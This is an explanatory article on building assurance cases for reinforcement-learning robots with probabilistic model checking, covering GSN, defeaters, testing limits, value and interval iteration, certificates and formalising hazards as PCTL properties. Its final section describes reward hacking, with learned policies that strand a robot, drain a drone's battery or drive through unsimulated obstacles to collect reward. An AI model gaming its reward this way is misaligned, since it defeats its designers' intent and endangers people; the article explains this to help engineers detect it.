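# Assurance cases for learning-enabled systems using probabilistic model checking

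## Assurance cases and reinforcement learning: the background

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system meets a stated requirement in a stated setting. When the requirement concerns harm, engineers usually call the argument a safety case. Developers write assurance cases partly to guide their own work and partly to give regulators something definite to examine before the system goes into use.

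Assurance cases were first developed for machines whose behaviour people had designed in detail. They fit less easily with learning-enabled systems, in which machine learning produced at least one component, such as the controller that steers a vehicle. Probabilistic model checking provides one kind of evidence for such systems. Engineers build a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, and a program uses the model to compute the probability of a specified bad event. Engineers then need several further steps, any of which can fail, to get from that probability to a claim about a real machine.

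### The parts of a case

Most engineers who draw their assurance cases use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the early 1990s. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, give a compact example for a robot that patrols four waypoints in a nuclear store and measures radiation. A rectangle at the top of the diagram holds the top claim, that the robot satisfies a set of safety properties. A parallelogram below it holds the strategy, which is to argue property by property. The rectangles below that each hold a sub-claim about one property, for instance that the robot always halts in its emergency mode. A rounded box beside each sub-claim gives its context, here the exact formula that defines the property. Circles at the bottom point to the evidence, here the output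 of PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. Arrows with solid heads mean "supported by", and those with hollow heads mean "in the context of".

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) warns that its graphical notation only documents an argument and does not establish its truth. The international standard on assurance cases, *Systems and software engineering* (2022), defines a vocabulary and a top-level structure but sets no requirements for the quality of the content.

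The top claim of an assurance case needs to be specific. Nobody can show that "the robot is safe", because the claim leaves open which robot, where, and how safe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends naming the system and model versions, the tasks, the operating domain (the conditions of intended use) and the criteria for acceptable risk in the claim. It also recommends listing the changes that would require revalidating the system. This list matters more than usual for a learned controller, since developers may retrain it every few weeks.

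A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of an assurance case. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. Its defeater is the possibility of unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. Reviewers can investigate this possibility, and the developers must then answer it with data, restrict the drone to low altitude, or openly accept the remaining doubt. Under the scheme in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a claim becomes unsupported if an exploratory defeater, which raises a doubt, survives investigation, and false if an exact defeater, which contradicts the claim, survives. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter style of case, calls for a systematic search for defeaters and a record of those that the developers have answered. The record is useful because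 later reviewers will often think of the same objection, and the engineer who answered it may have left by then.

### Reinforcement learning by example

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Nobody tells it which actions are correct. Training produces a policy, which is a rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. Policies are now often neural networks.

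Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning gives an example in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. A mobile robot collects empty soda cans in an office. Its battery charge is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery dies during a search, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

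To turn this into a Markov decision process (MDP), the modeller lists the states, the actions available in each state, and the probability *p(s′ | s, a)* of moving to each possible next state *s′* after taking action *a* in state *s*. For each state and action, these probabilities add up to 1. In the textbook's robot example, a search that starts with a high battery ends with it either high or low, and a search that starts with a low battery either leaves it low or drains it completely. "Markov" means that the modeller's description of the state must include everything about the past that affects what happens next. If an old battery drains faster than a new one, the state must include the battery's age as well as its charge.

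An MDP leaves the choice of action open, and a policy, such as "search when high, recharge when low", specifies which action to take in each state. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, which has states and probabilities but no choices. The probability that the robot ever strands itself then has a definite value.

### Why a learned policy is hard to argue about

Engineers wrote the safety rules of the nuclear inspection robot by hand. The robot slows down above one radiation threshold, and above a second it stops and waits for retrieval. A reviewer can read those rules, compare them with the requirement and ask why the thresholds have the values they do. With a neural network policy, a reviewer can feed in an input and see which action comes out, but nobody wrote down what the policy should do in each state, so there are no rules to compare with the requirement. In *Assuring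 the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) count this opacity among the main obstacles to using such policies where safety matters.

The reward that developers write down is only a proxy for what they want, so it cannot replace the missing specification. A policy can earn a high reward while violating the requirement, and the can-collecting robot shows how easily this happens. Suppose a search brings in five cans on average and waiting brings in very few. Suppose also that a search leaves a high battery high nine times in ten, and avoids draining a low battery nine times in ten. A policy that recharges whenever the battery is low earns about 4.55 per period and never strands the robot. A policy that always searches earns 4.60 and strands the robot once in every twenty periods on average. Training that works perfectly will therefore produce the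 second policy. The designer penalised stranding too lightly, and the total reward does not reveal this mistake.

A controller's action helps determine what it faces a moment later, whereas an image classifier does not influence which image it sees next. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that a policy can behave robustly at every step and still become unsafe over a long run, because small errors compound. They distinguish checks of one decision (with an obstacle straight ahead, does the network ever choose "forward"?) from checks of whole trajectories (does the vehicle ever reach a collision?). Single-step checks are more mature, but most safety requirements concern trajectories. Over a 500-step mission, even a fault with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance at each step has a nearly 5% chance of occurring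 at least once.

Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, made an early attempt to draw a safety case despite these difficulties. Their top claim is that the system is "acceptably safe", with context boxes defining "acceptably safe", the system and its environment. The supporting claims are that the system is in a safe configuration, that it can reconfigure itself safely as it learns and that, failing this, it can move safely into a fail-safe state. They also recognised that choosing rewards and costs involves a dilemma, since an over-protective scheme loses the benefit of learning and a liberal one raises the risk.

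Bragg and Habli deliberately left out the evidence, so theirs is the outline of a case. It is unusually demanding because the system they had in mind keeps learning in service, so the claim of safe reconfiguration covers policies that do not exist yet. Imrie and colleagues have since adapted AMLAS, a staged method for building safety cases for machine learning, to reinforcement learning, with verification of a trained policy before deployment. The argument from probabilistic model checking likewise needs a fixed policy, because the probability must be recomputed if the policy changes.

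### How far testing goes

Running the finished system many times and counting the failures works well for modest claims. The limits of this method follow from a short calculation.

Suppose that *n* independent runs, in conditions representative of real use, produce no failures. If the true probability of failure per run were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, brought this rule to the attention of surgeons reporting operations with zero complications. They credit it to Hanley and recommend it for *n* above 30.

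A claim that a robot fails in at most 1 run in 10,000, at 95% confidence, needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. The risk bound, 1 in 10,000, is the maximum failure rate, and the confidence level, 95%, expresses how sure the evidence makes us of that bound. Keeping the bound and raising the confidence to 99% takes 46,000 failure-free runs. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 that contains the same figures. For equipment in continuous operation at the most demanding level, the table requires 3 billion failure-free hours at 95% confidence, or roughly 340,000 years for a single machine.

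Daniels and Tudor insist that any change to the software restarts the experiment, unless someone can justify carrying over the data from those runs, and that test conditions must match conditions of use. Both requirements are demanding for reinforcement learning because retraining produces a new policy, which may steer the system into states that the old one never visited. The old policy's 30,000 clean runs are therefore weak evidence about the new one. Even if the policy is unchanged, one failure in the series raises the bound from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. If the developers retrain to remove the fault, they must start counting runs from zero again.

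Daniels and Tudor reject the assumption that software has a constant probability of failure. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a fault and then failed on 29 February 2020. The example is fair, but it seems to be mainly an objection to the choice of test conditions. A constant failure probability is a reasonable description when each run starts from a random draw of realistic conditions and nothing carries over between runs. It is hard to know whether the draws are realistic and include rare conditions such as leap days.

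The 3/*n* rule ignores anything known before the first run. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a Bayesian alternative for autonomous vehicles. The developers state a prior confidence, based on verification and simulation, that the vehicle meets its safety goal, and failure-free driving then increases that confidence. A well-founded prior can greatly reduce the road testing needed, but it must be supported by other kinds of evidence.

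### From a computed probability to a claim about a system

Probabilistic model checking could provide that other kind of evidence. A checker's calculation covers every execution that the model allows, without waiting for a failure to appear in a sample, so it can analyse even an event with a probability of one in a million. After retraining, engineers can put the new policy into the model and repeat the calculation, which usually takes far fewer resources than running another 30,000 missions.

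The result, however, is a fact about a model. To carry it over to the deployed system, the case has to establish five premises.

1. *The checker's number is right for the model.* A programming error or a badly rounded calculation can give a wrong probability even when the model is perfect.
2. *The property expresses the hazard.* The checker evaluates only the formula that someone wrote, and a formula about hitting obstacles does not cover a robot that parks across a fire exit.
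3. *The model contains the deployed policy.* A probability computed for an earlier or simplified version of the policy describes a different system.
4. *The model's probabilities fit the environment.* If the wheels slip once in 50 turns and the model has them slipping once in 500, the checker will compute a precise answer to the wrong problem.
5. *Operation stays within the model, or a runtime check intervenes.* The calculation covers only the conditions that the modellers included, so outside them something else has to keep the system safe.

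Therefore the deployed system violates the requirement with probability at most *p*, at a stated confidence.

In a GSN diagram, the five premises would be sub-claims under the conclusion, each with its own evidence and defeaters. The conclusion needs all five, so careful work on the first, where the mathematics is strongest, cannot make up for a weakness in the fourth.

The phrase "at a stated confidence" is needed mainly because of the fourth premise, since people usually estimate a model's probabilities from observations. As in testing, if engineers watch 3,000 turns and never see a wheel lock, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability of a lock is at most 1 in 1,000 per turn, not that it is zero. But single turns are much easier to observe than whole missions, and one mission may supply hundreds of them.

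## How a probabilistic model checker computes the chance of failure

The first premise, that the checker computes the right probability of failure for the model, is hard to judge without knowing how the checker works. A robot with four states can illustrate most of the method.

### From a policy to equations

The robot is on clear floor, near an obstacle, at its goal, or crashed. It starts on clear floor. From there, it moves to the goal with probability 0.7 and near an obstacle with probability 0.3. Near an obstacle, it can either drive on or turn. If it drives on, it returns to clear floor with probability 0.8, crashes with probability 0.1 and reaches the goal with probability 0.1. If it turns, it returns to clear floor with probability 0.95, crashes with probability 0.02 and reaches the goal with probability 0.03. Once it reaches the goal or crashes, it stays in that state.

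The choice between driving on and turning makes this model an MDP. Fixing a policy σ turns the MDP into a Markov chain, called the induced chain, which moves from *s* to *s′* with probability *p*(*s′* | *s*, σ(*s*)). The policy may be a short table or a neural network, since the chain depends only on the action the policy assigns to each state.

Suppose the policy always drives on. Let *x*₀ be the probability of ever crashing from "clear" and *x*₁ the probability from "near obstacle". Each is the average of the values one step later, weighted by the transition probabilities, with 1 for a crash and 0 for the goal:

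*x*₀ = 0.3 *x*₁

*x*₁ = 0.8 *x*₀ + 0.1

Substituting the second equation into the first gives *x*₀ = 0.24 *x*₀ + 0.03, so *x*₀ = 0.03/0.76, or about 3.9%. The two equations cover every case, however many times the robot goes back and forth between clear floor and obstacles before its mission ends.

A realistic model has one equation for each state. The goal state leads only to itself, so its equation would be *x* = *x*, which any number satisfies. The checker therefore searches the model's graph for states that cannot lead to a crash and sets their values to 0 before solving the equations.

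### Writing the question in PCTL

"Does the robot ever crash?" is one of many questions that engineers might ask about the chain. They usually write such questions in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson proposed for Markov chains in 1994. Researchers soon extended it to MDPs, as Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, recount. A PCTL formula describes a set of runs, and the operator P refers to their total probability. The operator R, a later addition, refers to an expected total of rewards or costs. These are the main forms, with their values for the robot that starts in "clear" and always drives on:

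| Formula | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| P=? [ X near ] | the next state is "near obstacle" | 0.3 |
| P=? [ ¬near U goal ] | the robot reaches the goal and is never near an obstacle until then | 0.7 |
| P=? [ F crash ] | the robot eventually crashes | 0.0395 |
| P=? [ F≤4 crash ] | the robot crashes within four steps | 0.0372 |
| R=? [ F done ] | expected number of steps until the goal or a crash | 1.71 |

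X stands for "next", U for "until" and F for "eventually". F is shorthand for an until formula that puts no condition on the earlier states, and adding a step limit makes it a bounded until. To state a requirement, engineers replace the question mark with a limit. The formula P≤0.01 [ F crash ] is either true or false in each state, and it is false in "clear" for the robot that drives on. Engineers can also combine formulas, as in the airbag example trigger → P≥0.999 [ F≤2 deploy ] from Parker (2025), *Robust Verification and Control under Uncertainty*. It requires that whenever the sensor triggers, the airbag deploys within two time units with probability at least 0.999.

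*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) describes as standard the convention that the reward operator gives infinite reward to a run that never reaches the target. Under this convention, the expected number of steps to the goal alone is infinite for this robot, because it crashes on some missions. The last row of the table avoids this problem by defining "done" as either the goal or a crash.

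### One policy, every policy and the best policy

If the robot always turns instead, the second equation becomes *x*₁ = 0.95 *x*₀ + 0.02. The solution is *x*₀ = 0.006/0.715, or about 0.84%. An assurance case for a trained robot needs the value for the policy that training produced, which is 3.9% if the robot learned to drive on and 0.84% if it learned to turn.

Engineers can also leave the policy open and ask for the minimum and maximum over all policies. These include policies that remember the past or choose at random. A robot that tosses a coin at every obstacle, for instance, crashes on 2.4% of its missions. Haddad and Monmege (2016), in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, prove that for the probability of reaching a set of states, some policy that neither remembers nor randomises attains the minimum, and another attains the maximum. The extremes for the robot are therefore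 0.84% and 3.9%. The maximum satisfies the Bellman equation

*x*(*s*) = max over actions *a* of Σ *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *x*(*s′*)

in every state other than "crash" and those from which a crash is impossible, and the minimum satisfies the same equation with min in place of max. Because the equation chooses an action state by state, the checker does not need to list the policies. A model with two actions in each of 100 states has about 10³⁰ of them, even without memory or randomness.

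A maximum below the required limit would be strong evidence, because it would cover every policy that retraining could produce, as long as the model stayed the same. But the maximum is often close to 1, because most robots can drive into a wall under some policy. The minimum is more useful before training begins. If the requirement were a crash probability of at most 0.5%, no policy could meet it in this model, and the designers would need a better sensor or a slower robot.

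Finding a policy that attains the minimum is called synthesis. One method, policy iteration, starts from any policy and improves it. Driving on gives values of 0.0395 for "clear" and 0.1316 for "near obstacle". Turning once near an obstacle and then driving on as before would give 0.95 × 0.0395 + 0.02 = 0.0575, which is lower, so the method switches to turning there. It solves the equations again, finds that switching back would not help, and stops. The safer policy slightly lengthens the expected mission, from 1.71 to 1.82 steps. Parker reports that mobile robots in offices and care homes have run for hundreds of hours on navigation policies synthesised in this way. Developers who can synthesise a policy may not need reinforcement learning. If they train a policy anyway, comparing its risk with the synthesised minimum shows how much lower the risk could be.

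### PRISM, Storm and the number of states

Engineers rarely write out the states and transitions of a model one by one. They describe it in a modelling language, and the checker builds the states. In the language of PRISM, the robot takes a few lines:

```
mdp
module robot
  s : [0..3] init 0; // 0 clear, 1 near obstacle, 2 goal, 3 crash
  [go]    s=0  -> 0.7:(s'=2) + 0.3:(s'=1);
  [drive] s=1  -> 0.8:(s'=0) + 0.1:(s'=3) + 0.1:(s'=2);
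  [turn]  s=1  -> 0.95:(s'=0) + 0.02:(s'=3) + 0.03:(s'=2);
  [stay]  s>=2 -> true;
endmodule
label "crash" = (s=3);
```

The queries Pmin=? [ F "crash" ] and Pmax=? [ F "crash" ] then return 0.0084 and 0.0395. PRISM dates from around 2000 and is still under active development, with version 4.11 released on 9 October 2026. Storm is a newer checker built for speed. It reads PRISM's language and has a Python interface. Its version 1.13.0 came out in May 2026.

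Both tools have difficulty with large models because each new variable multiplies the number of states. If the robot is in a room of 20 by 20 cells, a model that records its cell, one of four headings and one of ten battery levels has 400 × 4 × 10 = 16,000 states. Adding a pedestrian, who may be in any cell, raises the number to 6.4 million, and a second pedestrian raises it to 2.56 billion. Storing one 8-byte value per state then takes about 20 gigabytes, not counting the transitions. According to Storm's website, most methods need the full system in memory.

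Symbolic methods make large models more manageable by storing repeated structure only once, in a decision diagram. PRISM used them to analyse how two Bluetooth devices find each other, in a model with 17,179,869,184 possible starting configurations. They work well there because the protocol is very regular. A model of a cluttered building with an irregular policy compresses less well, so engineers usually have to simplify it and justify the simplification in the assurance case.

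### Exhaustive analysis and sampling

Statistical model checking avoids storing the model's states. A program simulates many random runs of the model, counts how many satisfy the property, and computes a confidence interval for the probability. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, note that the method's memory use does not grow with the number of states, so it can handle models with billions of them. It resembles testing a finished robot, but simulated runs cost less than physical ones.

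Estimating the probability of a rare event by sampling takes many simulated runs. Estimating the turning robot's 0.84% to within a tenth of a percentage point, at 95% confidence, takes about 32,000 simulated missions. Estimating a probability of one in a million to within a tenth of its value takes about 380 million. An exhaustive calculation needs no simulated runs, and it also covers runs of unlimited length and every starting state. In the Bluetooth model, the exhaustive analysis found the worst case over all 17 billion starting configurations, which a random sample could easily have missed. Parker notes that it also exposed flaws in an earlier, simpler analysis.

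Choices are a more serious problem for sampling, because a simulator cannot run an MDP until something picks the actions. D'Argenio and colleagues observe that many tools silently pick them uniformly at random. For the robot this would give the coin-tossing figure of 2.4%, which is neither the best case nor the worst case and probably not the figure for the trained policy. Their own method draws many policies at random. Each policy is a 32-bit number, and a hash function combines it with the current state to choose an action, so the tool does not need to store a table of actions. The best sampled policy shows what is achievable, but the method cannot rule out a better or worse policy that it failed to draw. A claim about all policies therefore needs exhaustive analysis. If the policy is fixed, this problem does not arise, and statistical model checking is a reasonable fallback for a model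 too large to analyse exhaustively, provided that the assurance case includes the confidence level.

### How a converged answer can be wrong

Although the analysis is exhaustive, the usual algorithm only approximates the solution. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *The revised practitioner’s guide to MDP model checking algorithms*, report that most entrants in tool competitions use variants of value iteration. Value iteration starts with 1 for "crash" and 0 for every other state, then repeatedly recomputes each state's value from the current values of its successors. For the robot that drives on, the value of "clear" is 0.03 after two rounds, 0.0372 after four and 0.0389 after six. Each value is the probability of a crash within that many steps, so the values rise towards 0.0395 but never exceed it.

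Value iteration traditionally stops when no value has changed by more than a small tolerance, often 10⁻⁶, in the last round. But many small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose that at each step of a long patrol a robot has a 1 in 10 million chance of crashing and the same chance of finishing, and otherwise carries on. It crashes on half of its patrols. The first round of value iteration raises the estimated crash probability from 0 to 1 in 10 million. This change is smaller than the tolerance, so the program stops and returns that estimate. Such errors are a serious problem for a safety case because value iteration approaches the true probability from below, so stopping early underestimates the risk. Models of safety-critical systems also contain many small probabilities.

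Haddad and Monmege showed that this failure can occur without small probabilities. The version of their example that they tested has 21 states in a row. The system starts in the middle and moves left or right with equal probability. From every other state except the two ends, it moves one place further outwards with probability 0.5 and otherwise returns to the middle. By symmetry, it finishes at the left end with probability 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.001, PRISM stopped after 10 rounds and returned 0.000977. With a relative rule, which compares each change with the size of the value, it stopped after 780 rounds and returned 0.198. PRISM reported convergence and gave no warning.

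In *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, Baier, Klein and colleagues tried an example of this kind on three model checkers, and all three failed. On a version with 41 states and a correct answer of 0.5, PRISM returned about 0.194 and MRMC returned 0. Agreement between two tools is therefore weaker evidence than it seems if both use the same stopping rule.

They also measured how often this happens in ordinary use. Of 294 combinations of model and property from PRISM's own benchmark collection, 67 gave results that missed the intended accuracy of 10⁻⁶. Only 2 were off by more than 10⁻³, and none by more than 10⁻². In separate work on a simplified model of an error handler, however, the same researchers got 0.329 with value iteration and 0.687 with a sound method. Large errors seem to be uncommon in practice, but a user cannot detect them from the output alone.

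### Bounds from both sides

Interval iteration, which Haddad and Monmege proposed as the remedy, runs a second calculation alongside the first. It starts with 1 for every state except those that cannot lead to a crash, and its values come down towards the true probability from above. For the robot that drives on, the two calculations give these bounds on the crash probability from "clear":

| Rounds | Lower bound | Upper bound |
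|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03000 | 0.27000 |
| 4 | 0.03720 | 0.09480 |
| 8 | 0.03934 | 0.04266 |
| 12 | 0.03947 | 0.03966 |

The program stops when the gap between the lower and upper bounds is smaller than the tolerance, and the true value must lie between them. If the requirement were a crash probability of at most 5%, the upper bound would show by the eighth round that the system meets it. On the row of 21 states, Haddad and Monmege's program took 10,548 rounds and returned the interval from 0.4995 to 0.5005.

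Loops in which a policy can stay forever can keep the upper bound too high. Suppose the robot could also wait near an obstacle, which leaves it in the same state. When the checker computes the maximum crash probability, the upper bound for "near obstacle" starts at 1 and never falls, because waiting always preserves that 1. The algorithm therefore first finds such loops, called end components, and merges each into a single state, removing the actions that only stay inside it. The upper and lower bounds then converge to the same answer.

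Baier and colleagues found that the extra work increased running time only modestly on most benchmarks, and PRISM has offered interval iteration since July 2017. Other sound methods include *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019), which computes a candidate upper bound from the lower one and then checks it. It is not guaranteed to finish, but it did on every applicable model in a standard benchmark set.

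A tool that offers a sound method may not use it by default. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) lists PRISM and Storm among the tools that used ordinary value iteration by default at the time, and *Optimistic Value Iteration* found that several tools still did so a year later. An assurance case should therefore give the tool's version, the algorithm and the tolerance with each probability it reports. The tolerance also has to suit the requirement. An absolute error of up to 10⁻⁶ is harmless when the limit is 1%, but it can make the result useless when the limit is 10⁻⁷.

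### Certificates and verified programs

A sound algorithm can still give a wrong answer if the program that runs it has a fault. Besides unsound algorithms, Chatterjee and colleagues list programming errors, floating-point rounding and faults in third-party software that the checker calls as causes of wrong answers. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from methods meant to be sound. The published pseudocode for one such method had a small omission that affected only 1 of 78 benchmark models. An implementation of interval iteration for expected rewards in the checker mcsta failed to converge on some inputs.

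One response is to have the checker produce a certificate, which is evidence that a much simpler program can test. For an upper bound on a probability, the certificate is a list of claimed bounds, one for each state. The simpler program applies the Bellman equation once to the claimed bounds and confirms that no value increases.

One claim might be that the robot crashes with probability at most 0.04 from "clear" and at most 0.133 from "near obstacle". For "clear", the equation gives 0.3 × 0.133 = 0.0399, below 0.04. For "near obstacle", driving on gives 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.1 = 0.132 and turning gives 0.058, both below 0.133. The claim passes for both actions, so the crash probability from "clear" is at most 4% under every policy. A false claim of 0.03 and 0.1 would fail because driving on gives 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.1 = 0.124, more than 0.1.

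The test works because value iteration starts at or below the claimed bounds and stays there. Larger inputs to the Bellman equation never produce smaller outputs, and applying the equation once to the claimed bounds does not raise them. Value iteration converges to the true probability, so that probability also lies at or below the bounds. Lower bounds need additional evidence that the target is reachable, because values around a loop can otherwise satisfy the equation even if the loop never leads to the target. A safety claim usually needs only an upper bound on failure, so the simple certificate is enough.

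Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm and wrote a separate program to check them. They proved the checking program correct in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The checking program uses exact fractions, so rounding cannot affect its result. Together, an exact algorithm and an improved form of interval iteration produced valid certificates for 396 of 447 benchmark problems. Ordinary interval iteration often produced invalid certificates, probably because of rounding. Checking the certificates also helped the researchers find bugs in their additions to Storm.

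Model size is the main limitation. Storm usually generated a certificate within a minute for models of up to 100,000 states, but it usually timed out above 10 million. The robot with one pedestrian, at 6.4 million states, would be close to the limit, and a second pedestrian would put it far above it.

Kohlen and colleagues instead proved the solver itself correct, down to low-level code. Their version of interval iteration rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so rounding can widen the interval but cannot push the true value outside it. They added the code to mcsta, where it ran about as fast as the unverified code on 49 benchmark problems with between 1 million and 100 million states. A verified solver is probably the more practical choice for a large model, but for a small one a certificate has the advantage that a regulator can check it without trusting, or even running,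 the developers' solver.

Both projects leave part of the toolchain unverified, including the step that turns a description in a modelling language into states and transitions. Engineers can test this step by building the same model in PRISM and Storm, which implement it separately, and comparing the numbers of states and transitions. The comparison would not reveal a mistyped probability in the description, because both tools would read the same wrong number.

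## Turning a safety requirement into a property that can be checked

Even a perfect model checker computes only the probability that the model satisfies the formula it is given. The second premise is that this formula expresses the hazard. No program can confirm this premise, because a hazard is an event in the world that people first describe in ordinary language.

### From hazard to formula

Engineers usually start with a hazard analysis, which lists the ways the system could cause harm. They often build the list by applying guide words such as "omission", "early" and "late" to each thing the system does. For each hazard, they write a requirement on the system, then rewrite it as a formula. To write the formula, they must choose every time limit, probability and triggering condition.

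*Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) follows these steps for a robot that helps people dress. One hazard was the user obstructing the robot's path. The hazard analysis recommended tracking the user's position, with a warning at a set boundary, an emergency stop, or both. The researchers split this recommendation into three requirements and wrote them in the structured English of FRET, a NASA tool that translates it into temporal logic. One requirement is that the robot immediately pause and remind the user to keep still "when potentialCollisionDetected".

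The formula's condition refers only to detected collisions, so a robot whose broken sensor never detects one would satisfy it. A separate requirement covers detection, which must work "with a high level of accuracy". An assurance case that cited only the first formula would not address undetected collisions.

A domain expert used laboratory experience with dressing robots to help the researchers replace vague words with numbers. "Timely" became 30 seconds in one requirement and five time steps in another, and "high accuracy" became a probability of 0.9. These numbers also need to be justified. A checker might prove that the robot detects 90% of potential collisions, but whether missing the other 10% is acceptable depends on how badly the arm could hurt someone.

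The translation turned 146 requirements into 117 distinct formulas and exposed some mistakes. One requirement had the robot confirm a command as soon as anything was ambiguous, but two others had it use several input channels first. It also lost some content. Two requirements, that the robot listen for speech while playing audio and that it stop the audio when the user speaks, became the same formula, which covers only stopping the audio. Chakraborty and colleagues kept each requirement's original identifier, so a reviewer can trace a formula back to its hazard and notice such losses.

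### True formulas that leave the hazard uncovered

A small error in a formula can let an unsafe policy pass, and the model checker will not detect the error. Suppose a hospital robot must not block a fire exit for more than 60 seconds in any mission, but an engineer writes a property that limits the expected blocking time to 10 seconds per mission. A policy that blocks the exit for 400 seconds in 2% of missions, and not at all in the rest, averages 8 seconds and passes. The engineer should instead add a counter for blocked seconds to the model and limit the probability that it exceeds 60, although the counter multiplies the number of states by up to 62.

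A partial remedy that takes less work is to average over only the worst missions. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains policies with a limit on the average cost in the worst tenth of missions. For the hospital robot, this average is 80 seconds, which reveals the problem.

A requirement can also use the wrong unit of exposure. The four-state robot that always turns near an obstacle crashes on 0.84% of its missions, so it satisfies P≤0.01 [ F crash ]. If each mission takes two minutes and the robot works without a break, it completes 30 missions an hour, and the chance of at least one crash in an hour is 22%. A limit per hour would have revealed this risk. A developer could also halve the crash figure per mission by counting each delivery as two missions, without preventing any crashes.

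Now suppose that 5% of this robot's missions start at a charging dock near an obstacle and the rest start on clear floor. The crash probability is 2.8% from the dock and 0.84% from clear floor. The weighted average of 0.94% meets a 1% limit, even though the probability from the dock exceeds it. An average is reasonable for estimating the total number of crashes, but it understates the risk to a patient whose bed is next to the dock. The assurance case should therefore also report the crash probability from the worst starting state.

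A robot that never moves satisfies most formulas about collisions. For example, the four-state robot would have a crash probability of zero if it could wait on clear floor forever. The formula P≥0.99 [ ¬crash U goal ] excludes this policy because it also requires the robot to reach the goal. The turning robot satisfies the formula because it reaches the goal without crashing with probability 0.9916. Since the formula counts stalling and crashing equally as failures, engineers may prefer separate limits for crashing and for failing to arrive.

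Progress can be hard to define as a checkable property for a real robot. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) wanted to check that a small wheeled robot always makes progress towards its target, but the robot had no map, so they checked only that it never turns on the spot forever. All 260 policies from one training algorithm failed even this weaker check, because they could alternate between left and right turns forever.

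The position of the probability inside a formula matters too. Take the requirement that when a person steps in front of a robot, it stops within two seconds with probability at least 0.9. Here are two attempts to write it, with G for "always":

- P≥0.9 [ G (person → F≤2 stop) ]
- P≥1 [ G (person → P≥0.9 [ F≤2 stop ]) ]

If people step in front of the robot on only 5% of missions, a robot without brakes satisfies the first formula, because nothing goes wrong on the other 95%. It fails the second formula, as it should. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025) extended FRET to probabilities in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*. They chose where the probability goes in a sentence partly to avoid requirements being satisfied only because the triggering event is rare.

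They also point out that a probability operator applied to a statement about a single state can only give 0 or 1. The dressing robot's detection requirement seems to have this fault. Its formula requires that whenever a collision threatens, P≥0.9 [ collision_detected ] holds at that same moment. In any one state the robot either has or has not detected the collision, so the formula requires detection every time, and a detector that worked 95% of the time would fail. The formula errs towards safety by being too strict, but the 0.9 the expert chose has no effect. Referring to the next time step, with P≥0.9 [ X collision_detected ], would make the threshold take effect.

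### Why a high reward is not evidence

The can-collecting robot earned its highest reward with a policy that regularly stranded it. This is reward hacking, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes as an agent finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. The cause can be a flaw in the reward, as it was for the robot, or a gap in the training environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that earns reward for network coverage by hovering near users while its battery drains dangerously.

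A short calculation can reveal some flawed rewards before training. Suppose a robot earns 1 for reaching its goal, −1 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. A policy that crashes with probability *q* earns 1 − 2*q* on average, so driving earns more than parking if the robot crashes on fewer than half of its missions. The designer would have to raise the crash penalty to 99 to move the break-even point to 1%.

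*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) made this calculation for nine published reward functions. Seven gave more reward for crashing halfway to the destination than for staying parked. Even under the most cautious of the nine, driving earned more reward than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the paper's estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds.

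Gaps in the training environment are also a problem for model checking. If a simulator registers no contact with thin table legs, the robot learns to drive through them and collects its reward. If engineers then use the same simulator to estimate the model's probabilities, the checker will compute a low probability of a crash. Even a well-written formula doesn't correct this, because the error is in the model.

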